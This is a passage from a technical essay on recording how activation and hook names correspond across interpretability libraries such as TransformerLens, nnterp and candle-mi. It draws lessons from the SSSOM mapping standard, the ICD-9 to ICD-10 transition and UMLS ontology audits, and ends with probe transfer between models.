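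Inside the mixer, researchers can read the projections and the convolution, but the documentation lists no hook for the recurrent state. *Mamba Lens* (PyPI), an older port of TransformerLens, does have a hook for the hidden state, `hook_h_start`. The recurrent state is also central to the design of recurrentlens (PyPI, 2026).

Some hooks run only while the model processes a prompt. During generation, Hugging Face's Mamba code bypasses the convolution module, so the hook there doesn't run. For Gated DeltaNet, only the layer's input and output hooks run during generation. An experimenter who records a conversation with hooks that run only on the prompt could get activations for the user's words but none for the model's.

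TransformerLens can also reconstruct Mamba-2's hidden attention. By default, it leaves out the step size $\Delta_j$. If two tokens have the same default weight but step sizes of 0.1 and 2, the layer actually weights them 20 times differently. An option called `include_dt_scaling` restores the factor, and the layer's recurrence then satisfies

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} M_{ij}\, x_j + D\, x_i$$

where $D$ is a learned shortcut from a token's input to its own output. Anyone who publishes such a matrix needs to state which version it is.

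The standard verification program was built for transformers. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module* lists four main phases:

1. Compare the wrapped model with Hugging Face's original.
2. Compare it with TransformerLens' older reimplementation, using raw weights.
3. Repeat the comparison with processed weights.
4. Have GPT-2 score the quality of the generated text.

Phases 2 and 3 rely on a reimplementation designed for GPT-2-style models. According to the developers, the program also assumes transformer-style hook names, a particular way of moving normalization into the weights, and blocks with the usual submodules. They therefore gave both Mamba adapters an empty list of applicable phases and wrote 81 separate tests. The wrapped models' outputs match Hugging Face's bit for bit, so the exclusion doesn't mean the adapters are wrong.

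The exclusion is already loosening. More recent development notes in *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* report that small versions of Falcon-Mamba and Bamba scored 100 on the first three phases. Falcon-Mamba scored only 24.5 for text quality, which the developers attribute to the test model being untrained. These scores can't show that the recurrent state is named correctly, because the documented hooks don't include that state.

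One of the Falcon-Mamba tests does check the recurrence itself. Falcon-Mamba normalizes its $b$, $c$ and step-size values, which the original Mamba doesn't do. TransformerLens can optionally run the recurrence in its own code, and the result differs from Hugging Face's by about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. When the developers hid the normalization setting, the difference rose above $10^{-3}$, so the test would catch an adapter that treated Falcon-Mamba as an ordinary Mamba.

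## Recording how closely two terms match

Mamba-2's hidden attention matrix only partly resembles GPT-2's attention pattern. A two-column table that pairs the two terms would leave out the differences, and many readers would assume the terms are interchangeable. Biomedical researchers often share mappings in tables like this, and have had the same problem with terms for body parts and diseases.

### From "limb" to "extremities"

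Many biomedical ontologies contain cross-references, which are links from a term to an entry in another ontology or database. A cross-reference often means that the two terms are equivalent, but it can also mean that one is broader than the other or that they are loosely related. The link doesn't record which relationship applies.

Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)*, give an example of software following such links. They used OxO, a European Bioinformatics Institute service that finds matching terms by following chains of cross-references. In October 2021 they looked up "Free limb", a term in the Foundational Model of Anatomy, an ontology of the human body. Following a single cross-reference led only to "limb" in Uberon, the multi-species anatomy ontology.

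Two steps led to seven more terms. Some were fine, such as "limb" in the mouse ontology. One was marked obsolete, so nobody should map to it. Another, "Extremities", from a large US collection of medical vocabularies, usually refers to hands or feet. OxO also linked it to a different Uberon term, "appendage".

The link from "limb" to "Extremities" is useful to someone browsing related terms, but it causes errors when a program uses it to merge data, because records about hands then count as records about whole limbs.

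*Investigating One Million XRefs in Thirthy Ontologies from the OBO World*, by Laadhar, Abrahão and Jonquet, examines about a million of these cross-references. Matentzoglu and colleagues report that Laadhar's team concluded that the references' unclear meaning makes them "impractical or even impossible to reuse".

Lists of module names have the same weakness. A row that pairs GPT-2's `mlp` with LLaMA's `mlp` is right for a researcher who wants the output of the feed-forward sublayer, but misleading for one who wants to compare weight matrices, because LLaMA's `mlp` has an extra matrix.

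### When the United States changed its disease codes

Doctors record diagnoses as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which insurers use for billing and researchers use to track illness. On October 1, 2015, the United States replaced ICD-9-CM, its version of the ninth edition, with ICD-10-CM. *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification* (Caskey, Abutahoun and colleagues, 2018) reports that the number of codes rose from just under 14,000 to about 69,000. Government agencies published mappings between the two, with a separate file for each direction.

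In the change from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM, some old diagnosis codes had one exact equivalent. Others split into several new codes, merged with other old codes or had no counterpart. Researchers called the remaining, more complex mappings "convoluted". *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) cites a study by Boyd and colleagues of billing data from Illinois Medicaid, a public insurance program, in which 36% of the mappings were convoluted. Caskey and colleagues reported that 25% were convoluted for the codes that internists used.

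The official mappings could also change a diagnosis. The old code for pain in multiple joints was mapped to a new code for pain in one unspecified joint. "Angina decubitus", chest pain that occurs while lying down, became "other forms of angina pectoris", which omits the posture. Internists who sorted 295 mappings by clinical accuracy agreed only moderately at first (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). After they discussed their differences, kappa rose to 0.89.

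Coverage also depended on the direction of the mapping. The file from old to new codes included only 24% of the new codes, while the reverse file included 70% of the old ones. A researcher who used only the first file to find patients with some disease could miss everyone whose doctor had chosen a new code missing from that file.

After the change, some conditions suddenly appeared more or less common. Kusnoor and colleagues cite a study of hospital patients in Medicare, another public insurance program, in which the shifts ranged from −8.9% for cardiac arrhythmias to +10.9% for psychoses. The review found that researchers had generally not established the cause. An error in the convoluted mappings could produce such a shift, but so could doctors picking the wrong new code, or new codes that defined a disease differently.

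Coding the same cases under both systems helps separate these causes. Another study in the review, by Anderson and colleagues, did this with about 1.85 million US deaths from 1996. Under ICD-10, Alzheimer's disease entered the ten leading causes of death in eighth place, and chronic liver disease dropped out. The deaths were the same, and the new codes were assigned from death certificates rather than translated from the old codes, so the change of classification was enough to alter the ranking without any mapping error.

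Interpretability researchers can compare two names for an activation by using each to read it from the same model on the same prompt. Any difference between the values comes from the names or the code. If the values match, a different result in another model needs another explanation.

### A mapping with grades

Denmark went straight from ICD-8 to ICD-10. In *A unidirectional mapping of ICD-8 to ICD-10 codes*, Pedersen, Eriksson and colleagues (2023) mapped 8,596 of the 8,603 Danish ICD-8 codes by hand. A doctor graded each match from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) by how much of the medical content it preserved. The team skipped grade 4 to emphasize how poor the worst matches were. About 59% of the matches got a 1 or 2, and 3.9% got a 5.

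Terms with identical names didn't always get the top grade. "Pylephlebitis" (inflammation of a vein that leads to the liver) exists in both editions, but the match got a 2 because ICD-10 divides the surrounding conditions more finely.

The best match can also depend on the purpose. Pedersen and colleagues mapped the code "Senile dementia" to late-onset Alzheimer's disease, which allows a fair comparison of how common the disease was across decades. For a study that has to separate certain from uncertain cases of Alzheimer's, they suggest mapping the same code to "Unspecified dementia".

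### What an SSSOM record contains

The standard that Matentzoglu and colleagues proposed in 2022, SSSOM, turns the two-column table into a wider one. Each row is a mapping from a subject to an object, and the other columns describe it. These are the most important fields in the current version:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `subject_id`, `object_id` | the two terms |
| `predicate_id` | the relation of the subject to the object |
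| `mapping_justification` | the reason for the mapping, such as manual review or a comparison of names |
| `predicate_modifier` | `Not`, if somebody considered the mapping and rejected it |
| `confidence` | a number from 0 to 1 |
| `author_id`, `reviewer_id`, `mapping_date` | who proposed and checked the mapping, and when its author made it |
| `subject_source_version`, `object_source_version` | the versions of the two vocabularies |

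The subject, object, relation and justification are mandatory, according to Mapping Commons' *The SSSOM data model*, from the group that maintains the standard. (A term without an identifier can appear as plain text instead.)

The 2022 paper required a field that is now outdated, `match_type`, with values such as "lexical" for a match based on names. Matentzoglu, Flack and colleagues replaced it with `mapping_justification` in *A Simple Standard for Ontological Mappings 2022* (2022), because the same mapping can rest on names, logic and expert review at once. Version 1.0.0 later added a way to record that a term has no counterpart, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of sssom*. Mapping Commons' *sssom_version* describes a field introduced in version 1.1 for the version of the standard.

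SSSOM accepts any relation, but the common choices come from SKOS, a vocabulary for linking terms in different classification schemes:

| Relation | Meaning | In the other direction |
|---|---|---|
| exact | the terms are interchangeable in a wide range of uses | exact |
| close | the terms are interchangeable in some uses | close |
| broad | the object is the broader term | narrow |
| narrow | the object is the narrower term | broad |
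| related | the terms are associated in some unspecified way | related |

Confidence measures how sure the author is that the stated relation holds, not how similar the terms are. In an example from Mapping Commons' *SSSOM Official Data Model Documentation*, "braeburn" is a broad match for "apple (whole)" with a confidence of 1.0. The author has no doubt about the mapping, but "apple" still can't replace "braeburn" in a list of varieties. The Danish grades instead measure how much of the meaning survives.

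SKOS defines "exact" and "close" matches by whether people can swap two terms when they search for information. The test can be stricter for model internals. If two names refer to activations in the same model, an exact match should mean that the activations have the same values for every input, apart from rounding. If the names refer to parts of different models, the values will differ, so an exact match can only mean that both parts meet the same definition.

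In the second case, mapping each model's part to a general term is usually easier. For the 48 architectures in the first release of TransformerLens 3, mapping every pair would take $48 \times 47 / 2 = 1{,}128$ tables, while mapping each architecture to a common set of definitions takes 48.

### Which mappings can be chained

Going through a general term means following two mappings in a row, as OxO did from "Free limb" to "Extremities". Mapping Commons' *Applying Chaining Rules* lists the relations for which this is reasonable. Exact, broad and narrow matches can each be chained with others of the same kind. SKOS doesn't strictly guarantee this for broad and narrow matches, but the rules treat it as a default that nearly always holds. Chaining an exact match with any weaker relation gives the weaker relation.

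| Subject to middle term | Middle term to object | Subject to object |
|---|---|---|
| exact | exact | exact |
| exact | close, broad, narrow or related | the same as in the second column |
| broad | broad | broad |
| narrow | narrow | narrow |
| broad | narrow | nothing follows |
| close | close | nothing follows |
| related | related | nothing follows |

Exact matches can be chained for the output of GPT-2 Small's eighth block. nnterp's `layers_output[7]` matches Hugging Face's `hidden_states[8]`, which matches `blocks.7.hook_out` in TransformerLens with raw weights, so `layers_output[7]` also matches `blocks.7.hook_out`. But a program that used one rule to generate exact matches for all 12 blocks would get the last block wrong, because `hidden_states[12]` is already normalized.

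General terms make it especially easy to wrongly infer an exact match from a broad match followed by a narrow one. GPT-2's sequential feed-forward output and Pythia's parallel one are both kinds of feed-forward output, but that doesn't make them an exact match.

A chain of close matches can connect two terms that don't match each other. Suppose a researcher calls two activation vectors close if the angle between them is at most 30 degrees, a cosine similarity of at least about 0.87. A chain of three close matches can then end at a vector 90 degrees from the first, with a similarity of zero.

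Even exact matches become less certain along a chain of mappings. If each mapping has a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that every mapping is right is 81% for a chain of two and 59% for a chain of five.

Labels on the links would have made the limb example harmless. If "Free limb" is an exact match for "limb", and "limb" is related to "Extremities", then "Free limb" is only related to "Extremities" and a program shouldn't merge their data. But the "exact" label is debatable. Matentzoglu and colleagues use it for this pair in an example. However, "Free limb" comes from an ontology of humans, and Mapping Commons' *How to pick the right mapping predicates* gives the mapping from "human heart" to a "heart" that covers all species as an example of a broad match. Both choices are defensible, so a set of mappings needs a written rule for such cases. SSSOM has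 a `curation_rule` field for this.

A program that chains mappings must also account for rows that reject a match. Mapping Commons' *Inference* gives the example of xanthene, a small molecule, and xanthan gum, a polysaccharide. One row states that "Xanthene" in a chemical registry is an exact match for "9H-xanthene" in an ontology. Another states that "9H-xanthene" is *not* an exact match for "xanthan gum" in a medical vocabulary. Together they imply that the registry's xanthene isn't xanthan gum, but a program that ignored the `Not` in the second row would conclude that it is.

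The original chaining rules had no examples with rejections, as their author notes in the Rogue Scholar post *Transparent provenance for derived semantic mappings in SSSOM*. The post proposes a `derived_from` field that lists the mappings behind each inferred one. If someone later withdraws a listed mapping, maintainers can find everything that depended on it.

### Mappings that hold only under conditions

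An SSSOM mapping is supposed to be true without conditions. Matentzoglu and colleagues chose this rule because conditions would make mappings much harder to merge, and they admit that the rule excludes real cases. For instance, two clinical terms might be interchangeable only for adult women.

Matches between model internals often depend on conditions like this. For example, `hidden_states[8]` matches `blocks.7.hook_out` for raw weights, but not if TransformerLens has centered them. SSSOM offers a few ways to handle such conditions, none of them ideal.

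The version fields cover conditions that depend on a software release. They would be enough to record that a block's output in Hugging Face's library changed from a tuple to an array in version 4.54. Pedersen's team similarly treated ICD-8 codes that had changed meaning between Danish editions as separate dated entries, one for each edition.

Users can also add their own column, for example `ext_condition`. But software that supports SSSOM doesn't have to support extra columns, so a program could ignore the condition and apply the mapping everywhere.

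Building the condition into the term is safer. The object then becomes "`blocks.7.hook_out` with raw weights", and the mapping is always true. The drawback is that three independent yes-or-no conditions would turn one term into eight.

The 2022 paper also excludes mappings to a combination of terms. For example, GPT-2's keys are the middle third of the output of `c_attn`, so describing them requires an operation on a term. A vocabulary can avoid this by giving the result its own name, as TransformerLens does with `attn.k`.

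The `Not` is in a separate column, so users who have never seen a rejected mapping may read only the subject, relation and object, and mistake the rejection for a match. Matentzoglu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but accepted it because the alternatives were special symbols or a negative version of every relation.

### Eight mappings for model internals

The table applies the SSSOM relations to terms from several tools and architectures. The last column gives the conditions and the main differences.

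| Subject | Relation | Object | Conditions and differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| `transformer.h` in Hugging Face's GPT-2 | exact | `blocks` in TransformerLens 3 | both name the whole list of blocks, in order and counted from zero |
| `hidden_states[8]` in Hugging Face's GPT-2 Small | exact | `blocks.7.hook_out` in TransformerLens 3 | raw weights only |
| parallel feed-forward output, as in Pythia | broad | feed-forward output | the block adds both sublayers' outputs to a single residual stream |
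| `attn.c_attn` in GPT-2 | related | `self_attn.k_proj` in LLaMA | only the middle third of the first module's output contains keys |
| mean of the four streams in DeepSeek-V4-Flash | close | residual stream | for following how outputs build up; not for patching |
| hidden attention matrix in Mamba-2 | related | attention pattern in GPT-2 | weights can be negative and rows needn't sum to one |
| `mlp.hook_pre` in candle-mi 0.1.3 | not exact | `mlp.hook_pre` in TransformerLens 3 | the first is the sublayer's normalized input, the second an expanded vector |
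| $x_{\text{mid}}$ in GPT-2 | no counterpart | Pythia | both sublayers take $x_{\text{pre}}$ as input |

The exact match between `transformer.h` and `blocks` applies only to the lists themselves. The modules inside them may have different structures, and reading a block's output may return a different kind of Python object in each tool.

"Related" is a better label than "narrow" for `c_attn` and `k_proj`. A narrow match means that one term is a kind of the other. Keys are part of what `c_attn` computes, but LLaMA's key projection is not a kind of combined projection. Anyone who recorded the pair as narrow could chain it with true narrow matches and draw false conclusions. "Related" is vaguer, but it prevents this error because it can't be chained with narrow matches.

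The row for the mean of the streams is the most debatable. A researcher who tracks how outputs build up can treat the mean as a counterpart of GPT-2's residual stream, but one who patches activations can't. So the right label depends on the study, as it does for "Senile dementia". If a vocabulary can keep only one label, "related" is the more cautious choice.

Calling hidden attention a "close" match would be too strong, because a researcher can use both matrices to ask which earlier tokens contributed to an output but can't compare the sizes of their weights. The row specifies Mamba-2 because Mamba-1 has no heads.

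The rejected match between the two `mlp.hook_pre` names prevents the most likely mistake in the table, because any program that compares names would propose it. Written out with SSSOM's fields and invented prefixes, the record looks like this:

```
subject_id:              candlemi:mlp.hook_pre
subject_source_version:  0.1.3
predicate_modifier:      Not
predicate_id:            skos:exactMatch
object_id:               tlens:mlp.hook_pre
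object_source_version:   3.0
mapping_justification:   semapv:ManualMappingCuration
```

The subject and object differ only in their prefixes, so without the prefixes the record would look like a claim that a term does not match itself. If the `Not` were missing, the record would be a claim that the two terms match, which its author rejected.

To record that Pythia has no $x_{\text{mid}}$, an author enters the special value `sssom:NoTermFound` as the object and names Pythia as the source. If the author left the row out, a reader couldn't tell whether anyone had searched Pythia for a counterpart.

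## Checking a set of mappings for contradictions

People filling in SSSOM records usually consider one pair of terms at a time, but a pair that looks right on its own can contradict another pair in the same file. If both vocabularies include some logical rules, software can find many of these contradictions without subject expertise.

### Joining three medical ontologies

The UMLS Metathesaurus links more than a hundred medical vocabularies. PubMed, a search engine for medical articles, and the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov both use it. Terms from different vocabularies count as synonyms if they share a UMLS identifier. UMLS editors find candidate synonyms largely by comparing names, and experts then review them.

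In *Logic-based assessment of the compatibility of UMLS ontology sources*, Jiménez-Ruiz, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2011) tested these synonyms against the logic of three source ontologies: the Foundational Model of Anatomy (FMA), the cancer-focused NCI Thesaurus, and SNOMED CT, a large set of clinical terms. Whenever two terms from different ontologies had the same identifier, they added a statement that the terms are equivalent. They then used a reasoner, a program that draws logical conclusions, to look for unsatisfiable terms, whose definitions contradict themselves so that nothing could be an example of them.

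Each ontology was free of such terms on its own. The table shows what happened when the team joined them in pairs.

| | FMA and NCI | FMA and SNOMED CT | SNOMED CT and NCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| mappings | 3,024 | 9,072 | 19,622 |
| unsatisfiable terms after joining | 5,015 | 16,764 | 76,025 |
| conflicts over conservativity | 991 | 2,426 | 9,080 |
| pairs of mappings that contradict each other | 300 | 14,959 | 34,628 |
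| mappings removed by automatic repair | 570 (19%) | 4,077 (45%) | 13,358 (68%) |
| unsatisfiable terms left | 2 | 44 | 0 |

(The paper prints 63% for the last removal, but its counts give 68%. The file of surviving mappings has 6,264 entries, which agrees with the counts.)

The 76,025 unsatisfiable terms are about a fifth of everything in SNOMED CT and NCI. They can come from far fewer mistakes, because an unsatisfiable term makes every narrower term under it unsatisfiable too. This is probably how 300 contradictory pairs between FMA and NCI could affect 5,015 terms.

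### Conservativity, consistency and locality

The audit rests on three principles. Conservativity means that mappings shouldn't create new relations between terms of the same ontology, since their purpose is to connect two ontologies and not to revise either one. FMA has the terms "Joint" and "Set of joints", and neither is a kind of the other. UMLS gives both of them the same identifier as SNOMED CT's "Joint structure", so

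$$\text{Joint} = \text{Joint structure} = \text{Set of joints}$$

A single knee joint would then be a set of joints. At least one of the two mappings is likely to be wrong.

Checking conservativity is extremely hard in general, but it is easy for UMLS because every mapping says that one term from each ontology is equivalent. A program only has to find two terms in one ontology that map to the same term in the other, then use the reasoner to check whether the first ontology already implies that the two are equivalent.

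The consistency principle requires that no term become unsatisfiable when the ontologies are joined. The example in the paper concerns lymphokines, proteins that immune cells use as signals and that doctors can also give as drugs. UMLS equates FMA's "Lymphokine" with NCI's "Therapeutic lymphokine", and it equates the two ontologies' terms for "Protein". The contradiction needs three more statements:

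1. In FMA, every lymphokine is a protein.
2. In NCI, every therapeutic lymphokine is a pharmacologic substance.
3. In NCI, no pharmacologic substance is a protein.

The mapping would make a lymphokine both a protein and not a protein. Weakening it to "a therapeutic lymphokine is a kind of lymphokine" wouldn't help, because the drug would still count as a protein. Replacing it with a "related" link would remove the contradiction.

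The check depends entirely on the third statement. If NCI's editors had not recorded that the two categories exclude each other, both mappings would have passed. A vocabulary with few statements about what can't overlap therefore produces few warnings, even if many of its mappings are wrong.

Running the reasoner on FMA and NCI together took almost 70 hours, so the team used a shortcut that analyzes each ontology separately. It looks for two mapped terms where one ontology places the first under the second, while the other ontology makes their counterparts mutually exclusive. Every pair it finds is a real contradiction, but it can miss contradictions that involve longer chains of statements. (The paper's description of the 70-hour run gives more than 15,000 unsatisfiable terms, which conflicts with the 5,015 in its results.)

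Locality is the principle that if two terms correspond, the terms closely related to them should usually correspond too. Jiménez-Ruiz's team used this principle to decide which mapping to drop when mappings conflicted. They gave each mapping a confidence value based on the share of related terms that also have counterparts.

For example, UMLS equates both "Upper extremity" and "Arm" in NCI with both "Upper limb" and "Arm" in FMA. That makes four mappings, and a program can resolve the conflicts by deleting just two of them in only two ways:

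- delete "Upper extremity" = "Arm" and "Arm" = "Upper limb"
- delete "Upper extremity" = "Upper limb" and "Arm" = "Arm"

The mappings in the first option have confidence values of 0.06 and 0.30. The program deletes the option with the lower total, so it removes these mappings and keeps the two that an anatomist would want.

### When the mappings are right

Correct mappings can also produce a contradiction if the ontologies disagree. In NCI, the visceral pleura, the membrane that covers the lungs, is located in a lung. It is also pleural tissue, which in NCI can only be located in a thoracic cavity. In FMA, the thoracic cavity is an immaterial space and a lung is material, and nothing can be both. UMLS maps "visceral pleura", "lung" and "thoracic cavity" correctly, but together the ontologies place the visceral pleura in something both material and immaterial.

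Deleting one of the three mappings would remove the contradiction but also lose a correct link and hide the disagreement. For such cases, Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues built a tool that suggests changes to the ontologies as well as to the mappings. It offered 19 repair plans for FMA and NCI, including deleting or changing NCI's rule about the location of pleural tissue. An expert has to choose between the plans.

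Interpretability tools can have the same problem. When nnterp's loading check rejects the attention pattern of gpt-oss, the error is in the check, not the mapping.

Automatic repair can only delete mappings, so it can't fix a conflict caused by a missing link within one of the vocabularies. For example, UMLS equates both of NCI's terms "Joint" and "Articulation" with FMA's "Joint". Anatomists use "articulation" as another word for a joint, so the two NCI terms may well be synonyms that NCI's editors never linked. The conservativity check still reports a conflict, and the repair deletes a mapping that was probably correct.

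The team admits that its repair, which removed 68% of the mappings, is "rather aggressive". Removing every mapping would also have eliminated the contradictions, so the zero in the last column of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. No medical experts had judged which deletions were right.

A consistent result can still be incorrect. After the last repairs, joining FMA and SNOMED CT still implied 973 new relations of the form "A is a kind of B" between FMA terms, and 586 between SNOMED CT terms. Some of these may be useful discoveries and others mistakes, and somebody would have to read them to find out which.

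### Errors in an answer key

Mistakes remain even in a set of mappings that many people rely on as a standard. Each year, the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative compares programs that match ontologies. In its anatomy test, which began in 2007, programs match an ontology of the adult mouse with the human anatomy in the NCI Thesaurus. The organizers score the results against a reference alignment, the answer key. About 50 programs took the test between 2007 and 2016.

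The key started with 1,544 equivalences, which its makers produced with software and manual work by experts. Dragisic, Ivanova and colleagues (2017), in *Experiences from the anatomy track in the ontology alignment evaluation initiative*, list the later corrections:

- In 2008 the organizers removed 20 mappings whose terms weren't in the ontologies. Until then, a perfect program could have found only 98.7% of the key.
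- In 2010 they deleted one mapping and weakened two others from "equivalent" to "a kind of", mostly because the merged ontology contained unsatisfiable terms. They also edited both ontologies.
- In 2011 they removed 28 mappings and added 24.

(A table in the paper reverses the 2011 figures. The version above leads to 1,517 equivalences and the reverse to 1,525, so it fits the final count of 1,516 better.)

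Weakening a mapping keeps some of its information, but the UMLS repair did not include this step. The 2008 errors should have been the easiest to prevent, since a program only has to check whether each term exists. Later studies reported more missing and wrong mappings in the key, but when Dragisic and colleagues wrote, no experts had reviewed these mappings since the 2011 changes.

### The double aliases in TransformerLens

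TransformerLens 3 renamed its hook points, so it needs a set of mappings from old names to new ones. Its migration guide refers users to a page about model structure for the full list. The May 2026 version of that page fails the same kinds of checks that UMLS fails.

As mentioned earlier, it gives `attn.hook_out` as the new name for two old ones, `hook_resid_mid` and `hook_attn_out`. In the standard block these are $x_{\text{mid}}$ and $a$. If both names refer to the same vector, then

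$$x_{\text{mid}} = a \quad\text{and}\quad x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + a \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_{\text{pre}} = 0$$

The residual stream entering every block would be zero for every token, even at the first block, where the stream contains the embedding. This is the same kind of error as "Joint" and "Set of joints".

The TransformerLens code shows that this is a documentation error. As of June 2026, the alias table for blocks maps `hook_attn_out` to `attn.hook_out` and `hook_resid_mid` to `ln2.hook_in`, which is the input to the normalization before the feed-forward sublayer. That input is $x_{\text{mid}}$, so the old names still return the right vectors.

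Anyone who follows the page to update their code would replace `hook_resid_mid` with `attn.hook_out` and get $a$ instead of $x_{\text{mid}}$. A probe trained on $x_{\text{mid}}$ would then be applied to $a$. Both vectors have 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, so the code would run without an error. Pythia has no $x_{\text{mid}}$, so the old name is correctly missing there, but the page's replacement exists and returns a vector.

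The page has other conflicts:

| Old name | Conflict on the page | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| `hook_mlp_in` | has two new names, for vectors of 768 and 3,072 entries in GPT-2 Small | never connects the name with the wider vector |
| `hook_scale` | shares the new name `ln1.hook_out` with `hook_normalized` | has a separate hook for each |
| `attn.hook_result` | has the shape of one vector per token, although the old activation has one per head | connects the name with the summed output in at least one type of attention |

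The two widths for `hook_mlp_in` are another mistake. The page lists it next to `mlp.hook_pre`, the expanded vector, with the note "via `mlp.in.hook_out`". In the code for ordinary feed-forward sublayers, `mlp.in.hook_out` is the new name for `hook_pre`, so someone probably put the wrong old name in that row.

The other listing for `hook_mlp_in` has the right width, but it pointed to a difference in behavior. In the older library, `hook_mlp_in` is the residual stream before normalization. The TransformerLens alias table from May 2026 maps it to `mlp.hook_in`, the feed-forward sublayer's input after normalization. By June, according to the TransformerLens source code, compatibility mode again returned the vector before normalization in most models, and users had to turn this hook on with a setting.

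The two vectors have the same number of entries, but they respond differently to an intervention. If a researcher doubles the vector before normalization, almost nothing changes, because the normalization divides the factor out. Doubling it after normalization doubles the input to the sublayer's first matrix. An experiment that used `hook_mlp_in` could therefore have given different results in May and June.

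The conflict over `hook_scale` is also only in the wording. `hook_scale` is the number that layer normalization divides a vector by, and `hook_normalized` is the result. When the learned scale and shift are moved into the next map, the entries of that result have a mean of zero, so they can't all equal the divisor, which is positive.

The contradiction over `attn.hook_result` is more serious. According to comments in the TransformerLens code for stored activations, the name refers to a separate vector for each head, or $12 \times 768$ numbers per token in GPT-2 Small. But in the alias table for DeepSeek's latent attention, it refers to the sublayer's output, which is the sum over all heads. A researcher can't recover one head's contribution from that sum.

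Some mappings fail in only a few architectures. The migration guide gives `hook_resid_pre` and `hook_in` as two names for the same array. In models with AltUp, such as Google's Gemma 3n, the residual stream is a stack of several arrays. There, TransformerLens uses `hook_in` for the whole stack and `hook_resid_pre` for the currently active array. The names are an exact match in GPT-2 but not in Gemma 3n, so the mapping needs to specify the architecture.

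### An audit in four checks

An audit of a vocabulary for model internals can use the same principles. Researchers can run the model and compare numbers, so unlike a UMLS audit, this one doesn't depend on editors having written down what can't overlap.

1. Find every name with two counterparts, in either direction. Ask whether the two counterparts are known to be equal.
2. Read each activation from a running model and compare its shape with the definition. This also shows whether the name exists.
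3. Test the equations that the definitions imply, such as $x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + a$.
4. Compare the neighbors of each part, meaning what comes just before and just after it in the computation.

A duplicate isn't always an error. With raw weights, Hugging Face's `hidden_states[8]` for GPT-2 Small has two correct counterparts in TransformerLens, `blocks.7.hook_resid_post` and `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`. A program that deleted either mapping as a duplicate would make the same mistake as the UMLS repair.

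The check should compare shapes axis by axis. The structure page describes `attn.q.hook_out` both as a single vector per token and as a separate vector for each head. In GPT-2 Small, these hold 768 and $12 \times 64$ numbers per token, so the totals match but the shapes differ. The test prompt shouldn't have 12 tokens, because the token axis would then be as long as the head axis, and a mix-up between them could go unnoticed.

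The equations catch errors that shapes miss. With the names from the structure page, a researcher who computes

$$x_{\text{mid}} - x_{\text{pre}} - a$$

gets $-x_{\text{pre}}$ instead of zero, because both names return $a$. The result would be the same if both names returned $x_{\text{mid}}$. A second equation, $x_{\text{post}} = x_{\text{mid}} + f$, can tell these cases apart, since it holds only if the name for $x_{\text{mid}}$ is right (assuming that the name for $f$ is).

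BLOOM is a good model to test this way because its attention module takes the residual stream as an extra input and adds it to the attention result before returning the sum. Unless the adapter separates the two again, `attn.hook_out` in BLOOM is $x_{\text{mid}}$, and `hook_attn_out` returns the wrong vector. Models that normalize a sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream need a similar check. TransformerLens lets an adapter redirect `hook_attn_out` to the output of that extra normalization, and checking the equation shows whether the adapter did so.

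Checking the equations does not catch every error. In a Pythia block, $x_{\text{post}} = x_{\text{pre}} + a + f$ still holds if somebody swaps the names for $a$ and $f$. The test for a token mixer would detect the swap, because only the attention sublayer passes that test.

Comparing neighbors helps when two libraries use the same name for different points, as TransformerLens and candle-mi 0.1.3 do with `mlp.hook_pre`. In an ordinary feed-forward sublayer, the TransformerLens point is right before the nonlinear function, while the candle-mi point is right before the expanding matrix. Comparing neighbors is less useful when every block is off by one. If a table pairs nnterp's `layers_output[i]` with Hugging Face's `hidden_states[i]`, the neighbors are shifted by the same amount and still appear to match. Comparing the values on a single prompt would reveal the error.

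If a check fails, someone should read the code before changing the mapping, because the documentation, the tool or an overly strict definition may be wrong instead. If the mapping is wrong, replacing it with a weaker relation or an explicit `Not` preserves more information than deleting the row. The audit should record the library version and run again for each release, since the meaning of a name like `hook_mlp_in` can change within weeks.

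## Testing whether a method works under the shared term

A set of names can pass every check in an audit and still lead a researcher to a method that doesn't work, like the logit lens on BLOOM. Methods therefore need tests of their own. From the cheapest to the most demanding, they are:

1. The tool gives the same outputs as the original model.
2. Activations have the expected shapes and satisfy the expected equations.
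3. Interventions change the output as the researcher predicted, and control interventions of the same size don't.
4. The method reproduces a known finding.

Lin's comparison of interp-engine with other tools tests outputs, and checking that $x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + a$ tests equations. nnterp's loading checks go a little further by confirming that an intervention changes the output. Almost any large change to an activation does that, so a useful test has to predict a more specific effect that might not occur.

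It helps to start by reproducing a finding that must hold. In the milk example, the original and corrupted prompts differ at a single token. Restoring the original vector at that token before the first block recreates the original run, so the patching score must be 1 in both Mamba and GPT-2. Any other score means there is a mistake in the hook or the code. Other findings are harder to use as tests. If a researcher can't find name-mover heads in a new model, the method may have failed, or the model may solve the task differently.

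### Carrying a probe from one transformer to another

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested how well interpretability tools work after being transferred from one model to another. They used 11 transformers from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, giving 110 ordered pairs. For each pair, they ran both models on the same unlabeled prompts and fitted a linear map from the source model's residual stream to the target's. Then they built a tool in the source model, applied the map to it and used the result in the target model.

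One tool was a sentiment probe. Another was a correctness direction, which scores the candidate answers to a multiple-choice question. To measure success on such questions, they calculated

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

where $E_0$ is the target's accuracy without any tool, $E_{\text{native}}$ its accuracy with a tool built in the target itself, and $E_{\text{carried}}$ its accuracy with the imported one. Gemma 2 9B's own direction raises its accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, from 64% to 85%. A recovery of 16% would mean an accuracy of 67% for this model, and a recovery of 88% would mean 82%.

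| Prompts used to fit the map | Recovery on ARC | Recovery on TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
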